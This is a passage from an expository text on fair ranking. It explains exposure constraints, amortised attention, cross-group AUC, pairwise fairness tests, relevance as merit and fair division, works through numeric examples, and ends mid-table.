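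Sorting by relevance puts the men first. They get $1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131$ units of exposure and the women get 1.174, which is 45% less, although the women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower. Singh and Joachims report a 30% difference, which is roughly the gap between the two groups' shares of total exposure, 64.5% and 35.5%.

No single list can give the two groups equal exposure. The closest list ranks a man first, then three women, then two men, and gives the men 1.743 units of exposure and the women 1.562. The site therefore has to vary the order at random. A ranking policy needs a probability for each possible order, and there are 720 orders for six applicants and more than two quintillion for twenty, so this looks like a very large problem.

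Singh and Joachims avoid this by working with the placement probabilities $P_{ij}$ alone. Exposure depends only on these, and so does expected DCG, so six applicants need 36 numbers instead of 720. If $u_i$ is the relevance of applicant $i$, the problem is

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} u_i\, P_{ij}\, v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = 1, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = 1, \quad 0 \le P_{ij} \le 1, \quad \mathbf{f}^{\top} P\, \mathbf{g} = h$$

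The two sums ensure that each position has exactly one applicant and each applicant exactly one position. The last condition is the fairness rule, where $\mathbf{f}$ encodes the groups and, if the rule uses them, the relevances, and $\mathbf{g}$ holds the position weights. Because the objective and constraints are linear in $P$, standard software finds the exact optimum quickly.

The solution is a matrix of the probabilities that each applicant appears in each position, but the site has to show actual lists. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that some weighted mixture of lists produces exactly these probabilities. To find one, the site picks an order that puts every applicant in a position where their probability is positive. It gives that order a weight equal to the smallest of those probabilities, subtracts the weight from the cells the order uses, and repeats with what remains. Each round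 reduces at least one cell to zero, so the process ends. A mixture of at most $(N-1)^2+1$ lists is always enough for $N$ applicants, which is 26 lists for six applicants. The site then draws one list at random for each employer, according to the weights.

If the rule is equal exposure, one optimal matrix has the best man and the best woning each spending half their time in first place and half in second. The second-best pair share third and fourth place in the same way, and the last pair share fifth and sixth. The decomposition takes only two rounds and gives a coin flip between two rankings: man, woman, man, woman, man, woman, and the same list with the sexes swapped. Each group gets 1.652 units of exposure on average.

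### Equal exposure, proportional exposure and proportional clicks

Singh and Joachims try three fairness rules. Let $E_g$ be the average exposure of group $g$, $U_g$ its average relevance and $C_g$ its average rate of clicks, where an applicant's click rate is exposure times relevance. For two groups, the rules are:

- equal exposure: $E_0 = E_1$
- exposure proportional to relevance: $E_0/U_0 = E_1/U_1$
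- clicks proportional to relevance: $C_0/U_0 = C_1/U_1$

The first is independence with exposure in place of approval. Singh and Joachims name the other two after the legal ideas of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Both take the relevance estimates as correct, which is often doubtful. For the six applicants, the best policy under each rule gives these results:

| Rule | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | DCG |
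|---|---|---|---|
| None (sort by relevance) | 2.131 | 1.174 | 2.647 |
| Equal exposure | 1.652 | 1.652 | 2.636 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 1.684 | 1.621 | 2.637 |
| Clicks proportional to relevance | 1.653 | 1.651 | 2.636 |
| Random order | 1.652 | 1.652 | 2.627 |

Singh and Joachims report that without a fairness rule, the men get 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the women.

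The rule about clicks is less merit-based than it sounds, because relevance is already a factor in clicks and dividing by it mostly leaves exposure. For a single applicant, the division leaves exactly exposure, so the rule applied to individuals requires equal exposure for everyone. In the table, the rule gives the men only 0.002 units more exposure than the women.

Equal exposure lowers the employers' DCG by 0.4% (from 3.8193 to 3.8031 in Singh and Joachims, who use natural logarithms). This is a weak argument for the method, though, because the six applicants are almost equally good, so no order can reduce DCG by much. Shuffling them at random would lower it by only 0.8%.

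Equal exposure lowers ranking quality more when the groups differ in relevance. When Singh and Joachims lower the women's relevances to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the equal exposure policy stays the same, because the rule does not depend on relevance. About every second applicant on the list is then unsuitable, and DCG falls by 21%.

Exposure can't be proportional to relevance here, because the men are now about 40 times as relevant as the women, and even a list with all the men on top gives them only 1.8 times the exposure. With logarithmic weights and a list that shows everybody, the last positions get too much exposure for a larger gap. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) proposes a criterion that is easier to meet. Items of comparable relevance must get comparable exposure, and relevant items must get more than irrelevant ones, but no fixed proportion has to hold.

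Results on real searches are less encouraging than those in the table. In *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) made each paper's exposure proportional to its predicted relevance in 112 academic searches. DCG over the top ten, as a share of the best possible, was 0.370 for sorting by predicted relevance, 0.279 for the fair policy and 0.249 for a random order. The fair policy therefore lost about a quarter of the DCG that sorting achieved, and its score was much closer to that of the random order. It was also barely fairer than the random order. Its squared distance from the ideal exposures was 6.22, against 6.29 for the random order and 7.22 for sorting. Proportional exposure depends on the size of the predicted scores as well as their order, and the scores were probably too close together to keep the relevant papers near the top.

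### Evening out attention over many searches

Group rules don't constrain differences within a group. Under the coin flip, the most relevant man gets 2.2 times as much exposure as the third man, though their relevances are 0.82 and 0.80. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this and note that their program also works with groups of one person.

Biega and colleagues start from individuals. Their principle, equity of attention, requires each person's attention to be proportional to their relevance. A single list almost never achieves this, because two equally relevant people can't both be first. They therefore apply the principle to running totals over a series of rankings. If $a_i^l$ and $r_i^l$ are the attention and relevance of person $i$ in ranking $l$, every two people $i$ and $k$ must satisfy

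$$\frac{\sum_l a_i^l}{\sum_l r_i^l} = \frac{\sum_l a_k^l}{\sum_l r_k^l}$$

Biega and colleagues call this amortised fairness. They scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every ranking. To measure unfairness, they take the difference between each person's total attention and total relevance, and add up these differences over all people.

For each new search, their algorithm chooses the order that minimizes this sum, given everything shown so far. Suppose two flats have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 and guests look only at the first result. After one search, the fair totals are 0.6 and 0.4 views. Putting the more relevant flat first leaves an unfairness of $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and putting the other first leaves 1.2, so the more relevant flat goes first. After two searches, the fair totals are 1.2 and 0.8, so the other flat goes first, because one view each leaves an unfairness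 of only 0.4. The algorithm continues to alternate, and after five searches the flats have three views and two, which equal their fair totals.

A quality floor limits how far a list may depart from the original order. The DCG of the new list, computed down to a chosen position, must be at least a fraction $\theta$ of the DCG of the original. With the version of DCG that Biega and colleagues use, the list with the second flat on top has 62% of the original's quality, so a 70% floor rules it out. The better flat then gets every view, and unfairness grows by 0.8 with each search.

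Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance and repeating one ranking 20,000 times. Unfairness grew steadily when they sorted by rating. With the method, when only the top place counted and there was no quality floor, unfairness fell almost to zero once every listing had had a turn in that place. Lower floors generally meant less unfairness. The method did better when the searches alternated among seven ratings, such as cleanliness and location, because a different listing came first under each one.

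These are simulations with assumed attention curves, and no real guest saw the lists. Attention can also be slow to even out. Geneva had 1,728 listings, so a full round took 1,728 searches. The process took even longer on data from the question site StackExchange, where each person appeared in few rankings.

A platform can choose to add up attention by company instead of by flat. Larger companies then earn more exposure, and Biega and colleagues treat whether that is fair as a policy question. Where relevance scores are doubtful or don't matter, as in a list of election candidates, they suggest giving everyone equal attention.

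### Fair on average, unfair in each list

The obvious objection is that no employer sees the average exposure. An employer who gets the first of the two alternating lists sees a page on which the women have 25% less exposure than the men. If the job has one employer and one search, the coin flip determines which group gets less exposure. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the random choice to the user's identity, so that a repeated search returns the same list. This is sensible for usability, but it means that exposure never evens out across one employer's repeated searches.

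The averaging argument works well for a search that thousands of people make, because each item then receives the attention that the policy assigns it on average. Heuss and colleagues likewise recommend their method mainly for frequent queries. The argument is much weaker for a single vacancy, where a candidate ranked low had a fair chance of attention but received little.

Singh and colleagues therefore measure the gap in each list, then average the sizes of the gaps. If this is applied to exposure, the average man has 0.156 units more than the average woman in one alternating list and 0.156 less in the other. These gaps average to zero, but their average size is 0.156.

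A site can reduce the problem without changing expected exposure or DCG, because many different mixtures of lists give everyone the same chance of each position. Instead of the two alternating lists, it could flip a coin between man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same list with the genders swapped. Everyone's chance of each position stays the same, but the worse-off group in each list now has 15% less exposure than the other group, instead of 25% less.

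Running totals can also come out fair when every ranking is wrong. Suppose a plumber has a relevance of 0.9 for plumbing jobs and 0.1 for wiring jobs, an electrician has the reverse, the two kinds of job are equally common, and customers look only at the first name. A site that always puts the electrician first for plumbing and the plumber first for wiring gives both exactly the total attention they deserve, and only the quality floor rules this out.

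Two people can receive the same total attention even if one gets it steadily and the other in occasional bursts. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) re-examines amortised fairness, and its workshop version, *Examining Distribution-based Amortized Fair Ranking*, replaces each person's average attention with its distribution over the searches. *Individually Fair Rankings* departs further from averages, with a training method that aims to place items from a minority group next to similar items from the majority, on the grounds that a basic level of exposure is not enough.

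### Measuring exposure, and lists where it is unknown

Averaging exposure ratios across lists can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a policy flips a fair coin to order two equally relevant items, one of which is protected. The protected item gets 1/0.631 = 1.585 times the other's exposure when it comes first and 0.631 times when it comes second. These ratios average 1.108, so the even policy appears to favour the protected item by 11%. The other item's average ratio is also 1.108, so each item appears to get more exposure than the other.

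The mistake is to average ratios. The differences in exposure, 0.369 and −0.369, correctly average to zero. Singh and Joachims compute ratios from the placement matrix, dividing one item's average exposure by the other's, which gives exactly 1.

Ratios also have no upper limit. If the only protected item ranks first, its exposure is 2.5 times the average of the others in a list of ten and about 5 times in a list of 100. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* checks eleven measures against thirteen such properties, including whether a measure is bounded and whether it shows which group is worse off. Most of the measures have only a few of these properties, and they do worst when the list contains the whole population, such as all the applicants for one job.

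A more basic problem is that an auditor who doesn't know how people read the page may be unable to say which group a list favours, because the answer can depend on the attention curve. Take the list woman, man, man, man, woman, woman. With logarithmic weights, the women have more exposure than the men, 1.743 units against 1.562. If employers read only the first four names, with equal care, the men have three times as much exposure as the women.

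Even a well-measured exposure curve is inaccurate for some pages, because items also compete with their neighbours for attention. Heuss and colleagues discuss outliers, which draw attention wherever they are on the page, such as a paper with thousands of citations among obscure ones. Nobody knows how much exposure the other papers on such a page get, so a ranking policy that uses the page can't be checked for fairness.

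Their method, FELIX, avoids these pages by choosing among the possible mixtures. It solves the linear program, which they extend to lists that show only the top $k$ items, and decomposes the result. It keeps the lists without outliers, adds the others back together into a matrix, and decomposes that matrix again, which may give better combinations. In their experiments, a paper is an outlier if its citation count is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average of the top ten. One paper with 2,000 citations among nine with 20 is 3 standard deviations away. Two such papers among eight with 20 are each only 2 away, so neither is an outlier when they appear on the same page.

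After 20 rounds, the chance of showing a page with an outlier fell from 39% to 20% on the 112 academic searches, and neither usefulness nor fairness changed. The workaround is clever, but one page in five still had an outlier and therefore unknown exposure. The method also assumes that an outlier stops standing out when it is shown with the right items, which may not be true of other things that catch the eye, such as clickbait.

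### Item scores and training for exposure

Most ranking systems give every item a score and sort by it, rather than solving a linear program for each search. Singh and colleagues prove that sorting by score cannot achieve every trade-off between usefulness and fairness. Their proof uses items that are equally relevant and differ only in group, so a fixed score must put all of group A above all of group B in every list, or the reverse.

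A score that looks at one item at a time can't minimize the exposure gap between groups, even with three items. If there is one A and two Bs, putting A first gives it an exposure of 1 and the Bs an average of 0.565, a gap of 0.435. Putting the Bs first reduces the gap to 0.315. With two As and one B, it is better to put the As first. The better order depends on which group is larger in the list, and the score can't take that into account. Putting the single item in the middle would reduce the gap further, to 0.119, but no fixed score can do that either.

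Adding random noise to the scores does not solve the problem, because the noise sometimes puts the wrong group entirely on top. A policy that reversed only those lists would be fairer and equally useful. In another example, Singh and colleagues average each group's clicks over many searches before comparing the groups. The highest possible usefulness was 13.36. With the gap between groups held at zero, the best fixed score reached 11.75, while a linear program that chose whole lists reached 13.21.

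They recommend predicting relevance first and then building each list with a beam search. The search adds one item at a time, always the most relevant one left from either group, and keeps the few best partial lists. Keeping four came close to the optimum on a small artificial dataset. On the COMPAS data and on German loan applications, the method beat a trained scoring model at most settings. On the loan data, though, the simpler method of keeping only one partial list worked better when fairness had most of the weight.

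Other researchers still prefer to train the scoring model for fairness, because the result is fast to use. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) trains a model in which every predicted policy must give groups equal exposure. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, let developers train for almost any goal they can write as a formula in the items' exposures.

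Their model draws the first item at random in proportion to weights computed from the scores, then the second from those left, and so on. Exposure is not proportional to weight. If three items have weights of 2, 1 and 1, the first gets 0.794 units of exposure and the others 0.669 each, so twice the weight brings only 19% more exposure. To estimate exposure, Oosterhuis and colleagues sample some lists and, at each position, add each remaining item's exact chance of coming next to that item's total. Software can then automatically compute how to change the scores.

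On two large web search benchmarks, this method learned to rank by ordinary relevance in about a third of the training passes that rival methods needed. For fairness goals it performed about the same as a simpler estimator, so its advantage there is mainly convenience. In an addendum, Oosterhuis and colleagues report that their gradient formula wrongly ignored the chance that an item is left off the list. They had not yet rerun the experiments with the corrected formula, so all of these results are provisional.

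## Merit, and ranking errors that fall unequally on groups

If a system scores one group's good items too low, a rule that makes exposure proportional to estimated relevance gives them too little exposure, and the result still qualifies as fair under that rule. In lending, separation guards against this by comparing people with the same true outcome. A ranking has no approvals from which to compute error rates, but an auditor can compute them from pairs of items. A pair is in the wrong order when an irrelevant item is above a relevant one, and the auditor can check which group's relevant items are ranked too low in this way more often.

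### Accuracy within and across groups

Suppose group A has a relevant item that the system scores 0.9 and an irrelevant one that it scores 0.5. Group B's relevant item gets 0.4 and its irrelevant one 0.1. Each relevant item can then be compared with each irrelevant one:

| | A's irrelevant item (0.5) | B's irrelevant item (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's relevant item (0.9) | Right order | Right order |
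| B's relevant item (0.4) | Wrong order | Right order |

B's relevant item always ranks below A's irrelevant one. An auditor who looked at the groups separately would miss this error, because the order within each group is perfect.

The usual measure of a score's accuracy is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random relevant item outscores a random irrelevant one. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define a cross-group version, the xAUC, which takes the two items from different groups:

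$$\text{xAUC}(a,b) = P(S_1^a > S_0^b)$$

Here $S_1^a$ is the score of a random relevant item from group $a$, and $S_0^b$ is the score of a random irrelevant item from group $b$. In the example, xAUC(A,B) is 1 and xAUC(B,A) is 0, the largest possible gap. The ordinary AUC averages over all four kinds of pair and is 0.75.

In the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe defended its score partly by pointing to similar AUCs for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own score on COMPAS data, with high scores for defendants unlikely to reoffend. Its AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend outranked a white defendant who reoffended violently only 60% of the time, where random ranking would give 50%. A white defendant who did not reoffend outranked a Black defendant who reoffended violently 81% of the time. A second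 learning method, designed for ranking, produced a similar gap.

An xAUC gap doesn't prove that a score is biased, though. The invented bank's loans satisfy sufficiency exactly. If approval counts as a score of 80%, refusal as 20%, and a tie as half, a blue applicant who would repay outranks a green one who would default 86% of the time, while a green applicant who would repay outranks a blue one who would default only 69% of the time. Yet the bank has misjudged nobody's chance of repayment, given what it knows. The gap arises because the groups have different base rates, which is also why calibration conflicts with equal error rates. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair requires the moral assumption that innocent people from each group should face similar risks of being misranked.

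If the gap needs closing, the order within each group can stay the same. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (2020) changes only how the two groups' lists are merged. In the four-item example, moving B's relevant item to second place corrects the one error. Kallus and Zhou instead rescale one group's scores. On the COMPAS data, this brings both cross-group figures to about 0.72 and lowers the overall AUC from 0.743 to 0.730. They include the adjustment mainly to show how much distortion equality would require.

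A bigger weakness of the xAUC is that it averages over the whole list, so an error near position 900 counts as much as one at the top. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) sets a stricter requirement that the groups' true and false positive rates be close at every possible cutoff.

### A recommender tested with random pairs

At Google, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, applied the same idea to a large recommender in live use. They count an item as relevant if the user clicks it. Cross-group pairwise fairness requires

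$$P(j \succ j' \mid j \in A,\ j' \in B,\ z) = P(j \succ j' \mid j \in B,\ j' \in A,\ z)$$

where the user clicks $j$ and not $j'$, and $j \succ j'$ means that the system ranks $j$ higher. The letter $z$ stands for what the user does after clicking, such as how long they stay. Comparing only clicks with the same $z$ keeps the measure from rewarding clickbait. Within-group fairness is the same condition with both items from one group.

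Ordinary click records are poor evidence of ranking errors because of position bias and because users never see most items. For a small share of requests, Beutel and colleagues therefore picked two candidate items at random and showed them in random order in second and third place. They recorded which item the user clicked and checked whether the model would have ranked it above the other.

They studied a sensitive subgroup of about 0.2% of all items. To reduce the gap, they retrained the model with a penalty whenever its ability to pick the clicked item correlated with that item's group. The table shows how much higher the accuracy was for other items than for the subgroup:

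| Pairs compared | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Within groups | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The original gap over all pairs is smaller than both the within-group and cross-group gaps, probably because a rare item is nearly always compared with an item from the other group, and a common item with one from its own. The figure for all pairs then compares the subgroup's cross-group accuracy with the other items' within-group accuracy. It leaves out the other items' cross-group accuracy, which is where they do best. An auditor who looked only at the combined figure would have missed most of the problem.

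Overall engagement did not change in most live tests. This is weak evidence that the fix was harmless, since a change to 0.2% of items could hardly have moved the total. The fix also made calibration worse. The original model had put subgroup items on top about as often as users preferred them, and the retrained one did so more often. Beutel and colleagues prove that calibration cannot guarantee pairwise fairness. For example, a model that predicts its group's average click rate for every item, say 30% for A and 20% for B, is calibrated in both groups but ranks every A item above every B item.

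### Whether relevance measures merit

All these measures need to know which items are truly relevant, and so does the rule that exposure should follow relevance. The argument for that rule has roughly four premises:

1. A ranking should give more exposure to items that merit more.
2. An item's merit is its relevance to the person searching.
3. The system's relevance scores are accurate enough to compare items.
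4. Past discrimination has not shaped the data behind the scores.

It is plausible that better job applicants should get more exposure, but this doesn't justify the rule that exposure should be proportional to merit. If one applicant is 10% better than another, it doesn't follow that the better one should get exactly 10% more attention.

Equating merit with relevance is harder to defend. Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that researchers chose relevance mostly because it was convenient. Relevance was originally meant to order results usefully for searchers. A job seeker benefits from being seen by employers likely to hire them, while an employer benefits from seeing qualified people who will stay. A score based on the job seeker's benefit can differ from one based on the employer's, and both can differ from what the applicant deserves.

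The accuracy of the scores is an empirical matter. Many systems infer relevance from clicks and correct for position. If 10% of users look at a position and 5% click the item there, the item's estimated relevance is 50%. But an item that is never shown gets no clicks, so this method cannot estimate its relevance. Correcting for position also does not remove the effect of a recruiter's preference for clicking on men.

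Balagopalan and colleagues set out five criteria that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to allocate exposure. They tested these criteria on two synthetic datasets and one of Wikipedia articles, each with 50,000 items. Simulated users clicked mostly near the top of the ranking, and a model learned relevance from their clicks, corrected for position.

| Demand | Meaning | Result |
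|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Worthier items get higher scores | Met |
| Consistency | Scores settle as data accumulate | Met |
| Stability | Repeated runs give similar scores | Met |
| Comparability | Ratios of scores match ratios of true worth | Met for groups, failed for individual items |
| Availability | Every item has an unbiased score | Failed |

Passing the credibility test shows less than the table suggests, because the test required only that the median score rise with each grade of true relevance. On one artificial dataset, the scores passed although their rank correlation with true relevance was just 0.09. The failure on availability means little, because that test required scores and true grades to have the same distribution, and a continuous score can hardly match grades from 0 to 4.

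The errors barely affected measured group fairness. On the other artificial dataset, one group got 2.18 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as the other according to the true grades, and 2.21 times according to the estimates. This offers only limited reassurance, because the artificial data was built so that the two groups were equally relevant.

The premise about past discrimination is the least secure. Amazon abandoned an internal recruiting tool that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) gives the less obvious example of promotion criteria such as attendance and leadership potential, which look objective but can reflect working conditions and career opportunities.

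Kleinberg and Raghavan model such bias by dividing one group's true quality by a factor above 1. With a factor of 1.25, a candidate worth 80 appears to be worth 64, which is 20% too low, so under proportional exposure they also get 20% less attention than they should. If the bias is large enough, requiring employers to interview at least one candidate from the underrated group raises the true quality of those interviewed.

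### When one group's merit is harder to estimate

Scores can be right on average for every group and still keep one group off the top of the list. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, describe a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants, whose staff read applications in ranked order. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest 1%. It has little about the 2,000 minority applicants, and gives each a 10% chance. These probabilities are calibrated, so about 990 majority and 200 minority applicants are qualified, but the class fills up before anyone reads a minority application.

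Their remedy, Equal-Opportunity Ranking, requires that the top $k$ always contain about the same fraction of each group's expected qualified members. If $p_i$ is the estimated chance that applicant $i$ is qualified and $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ applicants, then for every $k$

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap T_k} p_i}{\sum_{i \in A} p_i} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \in B \cap T_k} p_i}{\sum_{i \in B} p_i}$$

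To build such a list, a program sorts each group by probability and keeps adding the next person from whichever group leaves the two fractions closest. If the college reads down the list until it has found 500 qualified applicants, the expected results are:

| Order of reading | Applications read | Qualified majority found (of 990) | Qualified minority found (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 556 | 500 | 0 |
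| By probability, with places in proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,302 | 416 | 84 |
| Random | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

The new ranking gives both groups the same result as a lottery among all qualified applicants, but requires about a quarter of the reading. Reserving a share of the top positions for each group barely helps, because a sixth of the places yields few qualified people when each person has only a 10% chance of being qualified.

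The college has to read more than twice as many applications as it would in order of probability. Qualified majority applicants also lose out, as their average chance of a place falls from 51% to 42%. The college passes over people with a probability of 90% to read about people with a probability of 10%, which will seem unfair to anyone who thinks each applicant should rank by their own prospects. A reasonable reply is that the 10% reflects the model's lack of information and is weak evidence about any particular applicant. Reading these applications also supplies the missing data, so the model's uncertainty should shrink over time.

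Rastogi and Joachims assume that probabilities are calibrated within each group and that reviewers recognise merit without bias. Some calibration errors don't change the ranking. For example, if a model halves every minority applicant's probability, the numerator and denominator of that group's fraction both halve. Biased reviewers are a more serious problem, because the ranking only decides whose applications they read.

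Imprecise estimates can also favour a group. Suppose ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, and a college admits everyone who scores above 2. If a test measures one group exactly, 2.3% of that group get in. If the other group's scores contain random error as large as the real differences in ability, those scores are more spread out, and 7.9% get in. Halving the noisy scores would give the best prediction of ability, but the predictions would cluster near the average, and only 0.2% of the group would get in.

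*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies selection by raw scores. They prove that equal selection rates always raise the average quality of those selected, because many of the top scorers in the group with noisier scores were lucky. In a two-stage process, where interviews reveal true quality, equal rates at the first stage can lower quality for some sizes of shortlist. So a college has to know whether its scores are raw measurements or predictions before it chooses a remedy.

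### Changing only the demographic details

A ranker can also be tested without estimating merit. Economists have long sent employers pairs of CVs that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, so any difference in response must come from that detail. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated this test for hiring software in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*.

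For each of five jobs, language models wrote 100 CVs without demographic details, some suited to the job and some not. They then produced nine variants of every CV, each with a different mix of sex and name origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. A ranker like those used in hiring software scored each CV by its similarity to the job description. Nine measures applied to the original and its nine variants gave 90 results: 86 passes, 4 marked for investigation and no failures.

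No version's average score moved by more than 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranks were less stable: the average CV moved 4.3 to 5.3 places out of 100, and 84% to 92% of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. The version that moved most described an older woman with a disability, and it accounts for one of the four flags. The other three flags concern ranking quality. One of those three is for the original CVs, so that flag can't be a sign of bias.

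The 86 passes out of 90 are much weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. Seven of them come from comparing the original CVs with themselves. More seriously, the test ranks each version only against CVs of the same version. If the software took the same number of points off every older disabled woman, their order among themselves would not change, and eight of the nine measures would not detect the penalty. As in the four-item example, the order within each group would be perfect, but the test would not compare across groups. Only the average score could reveal such a penalty, and it rose slightly for all nine versions.

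The test also had no placebo version, reworded without any demographic detail, so some of the movement may come from rewording alone. Each version changes several characteristics at once, so it is impossible to tell which one mattered. Yashwant and colleagues say that the results come from a single run and need repeating before anyone relies on them. Ranking all versions together in one list would be a simple improvement.

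### Merit that nobody observes

Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the software ignores demographic details on a given CV, not whether the CV fairly records what the person can do. Software that ranked pilots by their unequal flight hours would therefore pass.

There is no general way to tell whether a gap in scores between groups reflects bias or a real difference in merit. If one group's scores average 64 and another's average 80, the first group may be underrated by a fifth or may be less prepared for the job. Proportional exposure is right in only one of these cases, but the scores are the same in both. An employer can rarely check against outcomes because, like a bank that refuses loan applicants, it almost never learns how well the people it rejected would have performed. It can hire or interview a random sample of applicants, but then it learns what its managers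 think of them, which may carry the same bias. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ranking and a decision about whether merit means present skill or what a person could have achieved with equal chances.

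## What exposure is worth to those who are ranked

Job applicants want to be hired, shops want to sell and writers want readers. Attention helps with all of these, but how much depends on who is looking and when, and constraints on exposure ignore both. A hiring site could give men and women the same exposure while showing men mostly to employers with well-paid jobs and women mostly to employers with badly paid ones.

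Two users and two items are enough to show the problem. Each user sees one item. User 1 clicks item A with probability 0.9 and user 2 clicks it with probability 0.1, while both click item B with probability 0.5. Each item's probabilities add up to 1, so the items are equally relevant overall, and proportional exposure gives each of them one user. There are two ways to do this:

| | A's clicks | B's clicks | Total |
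|---|---|---|---|
| A to user 1, B to user 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A to user 2, B to user 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The exposure rule permits either allocation. A platform that maximises clicks within the rule picks the first, which is much better for A and, by luck, no worse for B. Suppose instead that user 1 clicks B with probability 0.6 and user 2 does so with probability 0.4. The items are still equally relevant, and the platform still gives user 1 to A, because this yields 1.3 expected clicks in total rather than 0.7. B now gets 0.4 clicks, fewer than the 0.5 it would get if the platform flipped a coin. Maximising total clicks gives user 1 to whichever item gains more from having user 1 instead of user 2, even if the other item loses clicks as a result.

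### Ranking as fair division

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, borrow their approach from the branch of economics that studies how to share limited goods among people with different tastes. The goods here are the positions in each user's list. The impact on an item is the benefit it gets from its positions, such as clicks, bookings or revenue. Let $r_{ui}$ be the chance that user $u$ clicks item $i$ on seeing it, $v_j$ the share of users who look at position $j$, and $P_{ukj}$ the probability that item $k$ is in position $j$ for user $u$. Then the clicks that item $i$ would get in item $k$'s positions are

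$$\text{Imp}_i(P_k) = \sum_{u}\sum_{j} r_{ui}\, v_j\, P_{ukj}$$

and its actual clicks are $\text{Imp}_i(P_i)$. Saito and Joachims set two requirements:

- **envy-freeness**: no item would get more clicks in another item's positions, so $\text{Imp}_i(P_i) \ge \text{Imp}_i(P_k)$ for every pair
- **dominance over uniform random ranking**: every item gets at least as many clicks as it would if the platform shuffled every list, and at least one item gets more

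In the second version of the example, B fails both tests because it gets 0.4 clicks but would get 0.6 in A's place and 0.5 from randomly ordered lists. Neither test requires deciding how much exposure a given amount of merit deserves, a choice Saito and Joachims consider arbitrary.

They also prove that proportional exposure can lead to envy that grows with the size of the market. In their construction there are $n$ users and $n$ items, and item $i$ has relevance $(n-u+1)(n-i+1)/n^2$ to user $u$. Every user likes item 1 best, and every item is most relevant to user 1. Proportional exposure gives the last item only $2/(n+1)$ of the average item's exposure. Even if all of this exposure came from user 1, the item would get at most $4n/(n+1)^2$ of the clicks it would get from random lists. If it took the first item's positions, it would get at least $(n+1)/2$ times its actual clicks. With 100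 users and 100 items, the last item gets at most 4% of its clicks under random lists, and would get at least 50 times its actual clicks in the first item's positions.

This theorem is weaker evidence against exposure rules than it looks. The last item does badly because it is 100 times less relevant than the first, and proportional exposure is meant to give less relevant items less exposure. Anyone who accepts that principle won't consider the last item's envy a sign of unfairness. The small example is stronger evidence against these rules because its two items are equally relevant.

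### Multiplying the clicks instead of adding them

To find a ranking policy that meets both requirements, Saito and Joachims maximise Nash social welfare, the product of all the items' impacts:

$$\max_P \prod_i \text{Imp}_i(P_i)$$

If any item gets no clicks, the product is zero, so maximizing it can't leave one item without clicks to get more for the others. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives a convex problem, which software can solve exactly.

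In the second version of the example, the product is largest when A gets user 1 five times out of six, and B gets user 1 the rest of the time and always gets user 2. A then receives 0.75 clicks and B receives 0.5. B would get the same 0.5 in A's positions, so there is no envy, and neither item does worse than with random lists. The users' total falls only from 1.3 clicks to 1.25. But the solution breaks the exposure rule, because the two equally relevant items have unequal exposure, 0.83 and 1.17.

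When each user sees only one item, maximising the product always satisfies both requirements. The resulting policy is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy could give one item more without giving another less. With longer lists, the policy remains Pareto optimal, but the fairness guarantees become approximate because an item can't occupy two positions in the same list. These approximate guarantees also require each item to have several others with almost the same relevance to every user, which is plausible for hotels in a large city but less so for unusual items.

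More strangely, this method ignores how good an item is overall. Dividing all of an item's click probabilities by ten divides the product by ten under every policy, so the best policy stays the same. If both users click one item with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.08, each item gets half the exposure, and the users click 45% less than if they were always shown the better item. But the method also protects an item whose scores are too low by a constant factor, whereas proportional exposure would show that item too little.

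Saito and Joachims let a platform restore some weight to merit by raising each item's impact to the power $m_i^\alpha$, where $m_i$ is its total relevance. A larger $\alpha$ favours users. In their own two-user example, item 1 has relevances of 0.8 and 0.5, and item 2 has relevances of 0.3 and 0.4:

| Policy | Item 1's clicks | Item 2's clicks | Total | Item 2's clicks in item 1's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
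| Maximise clicks | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 | 0.42 |
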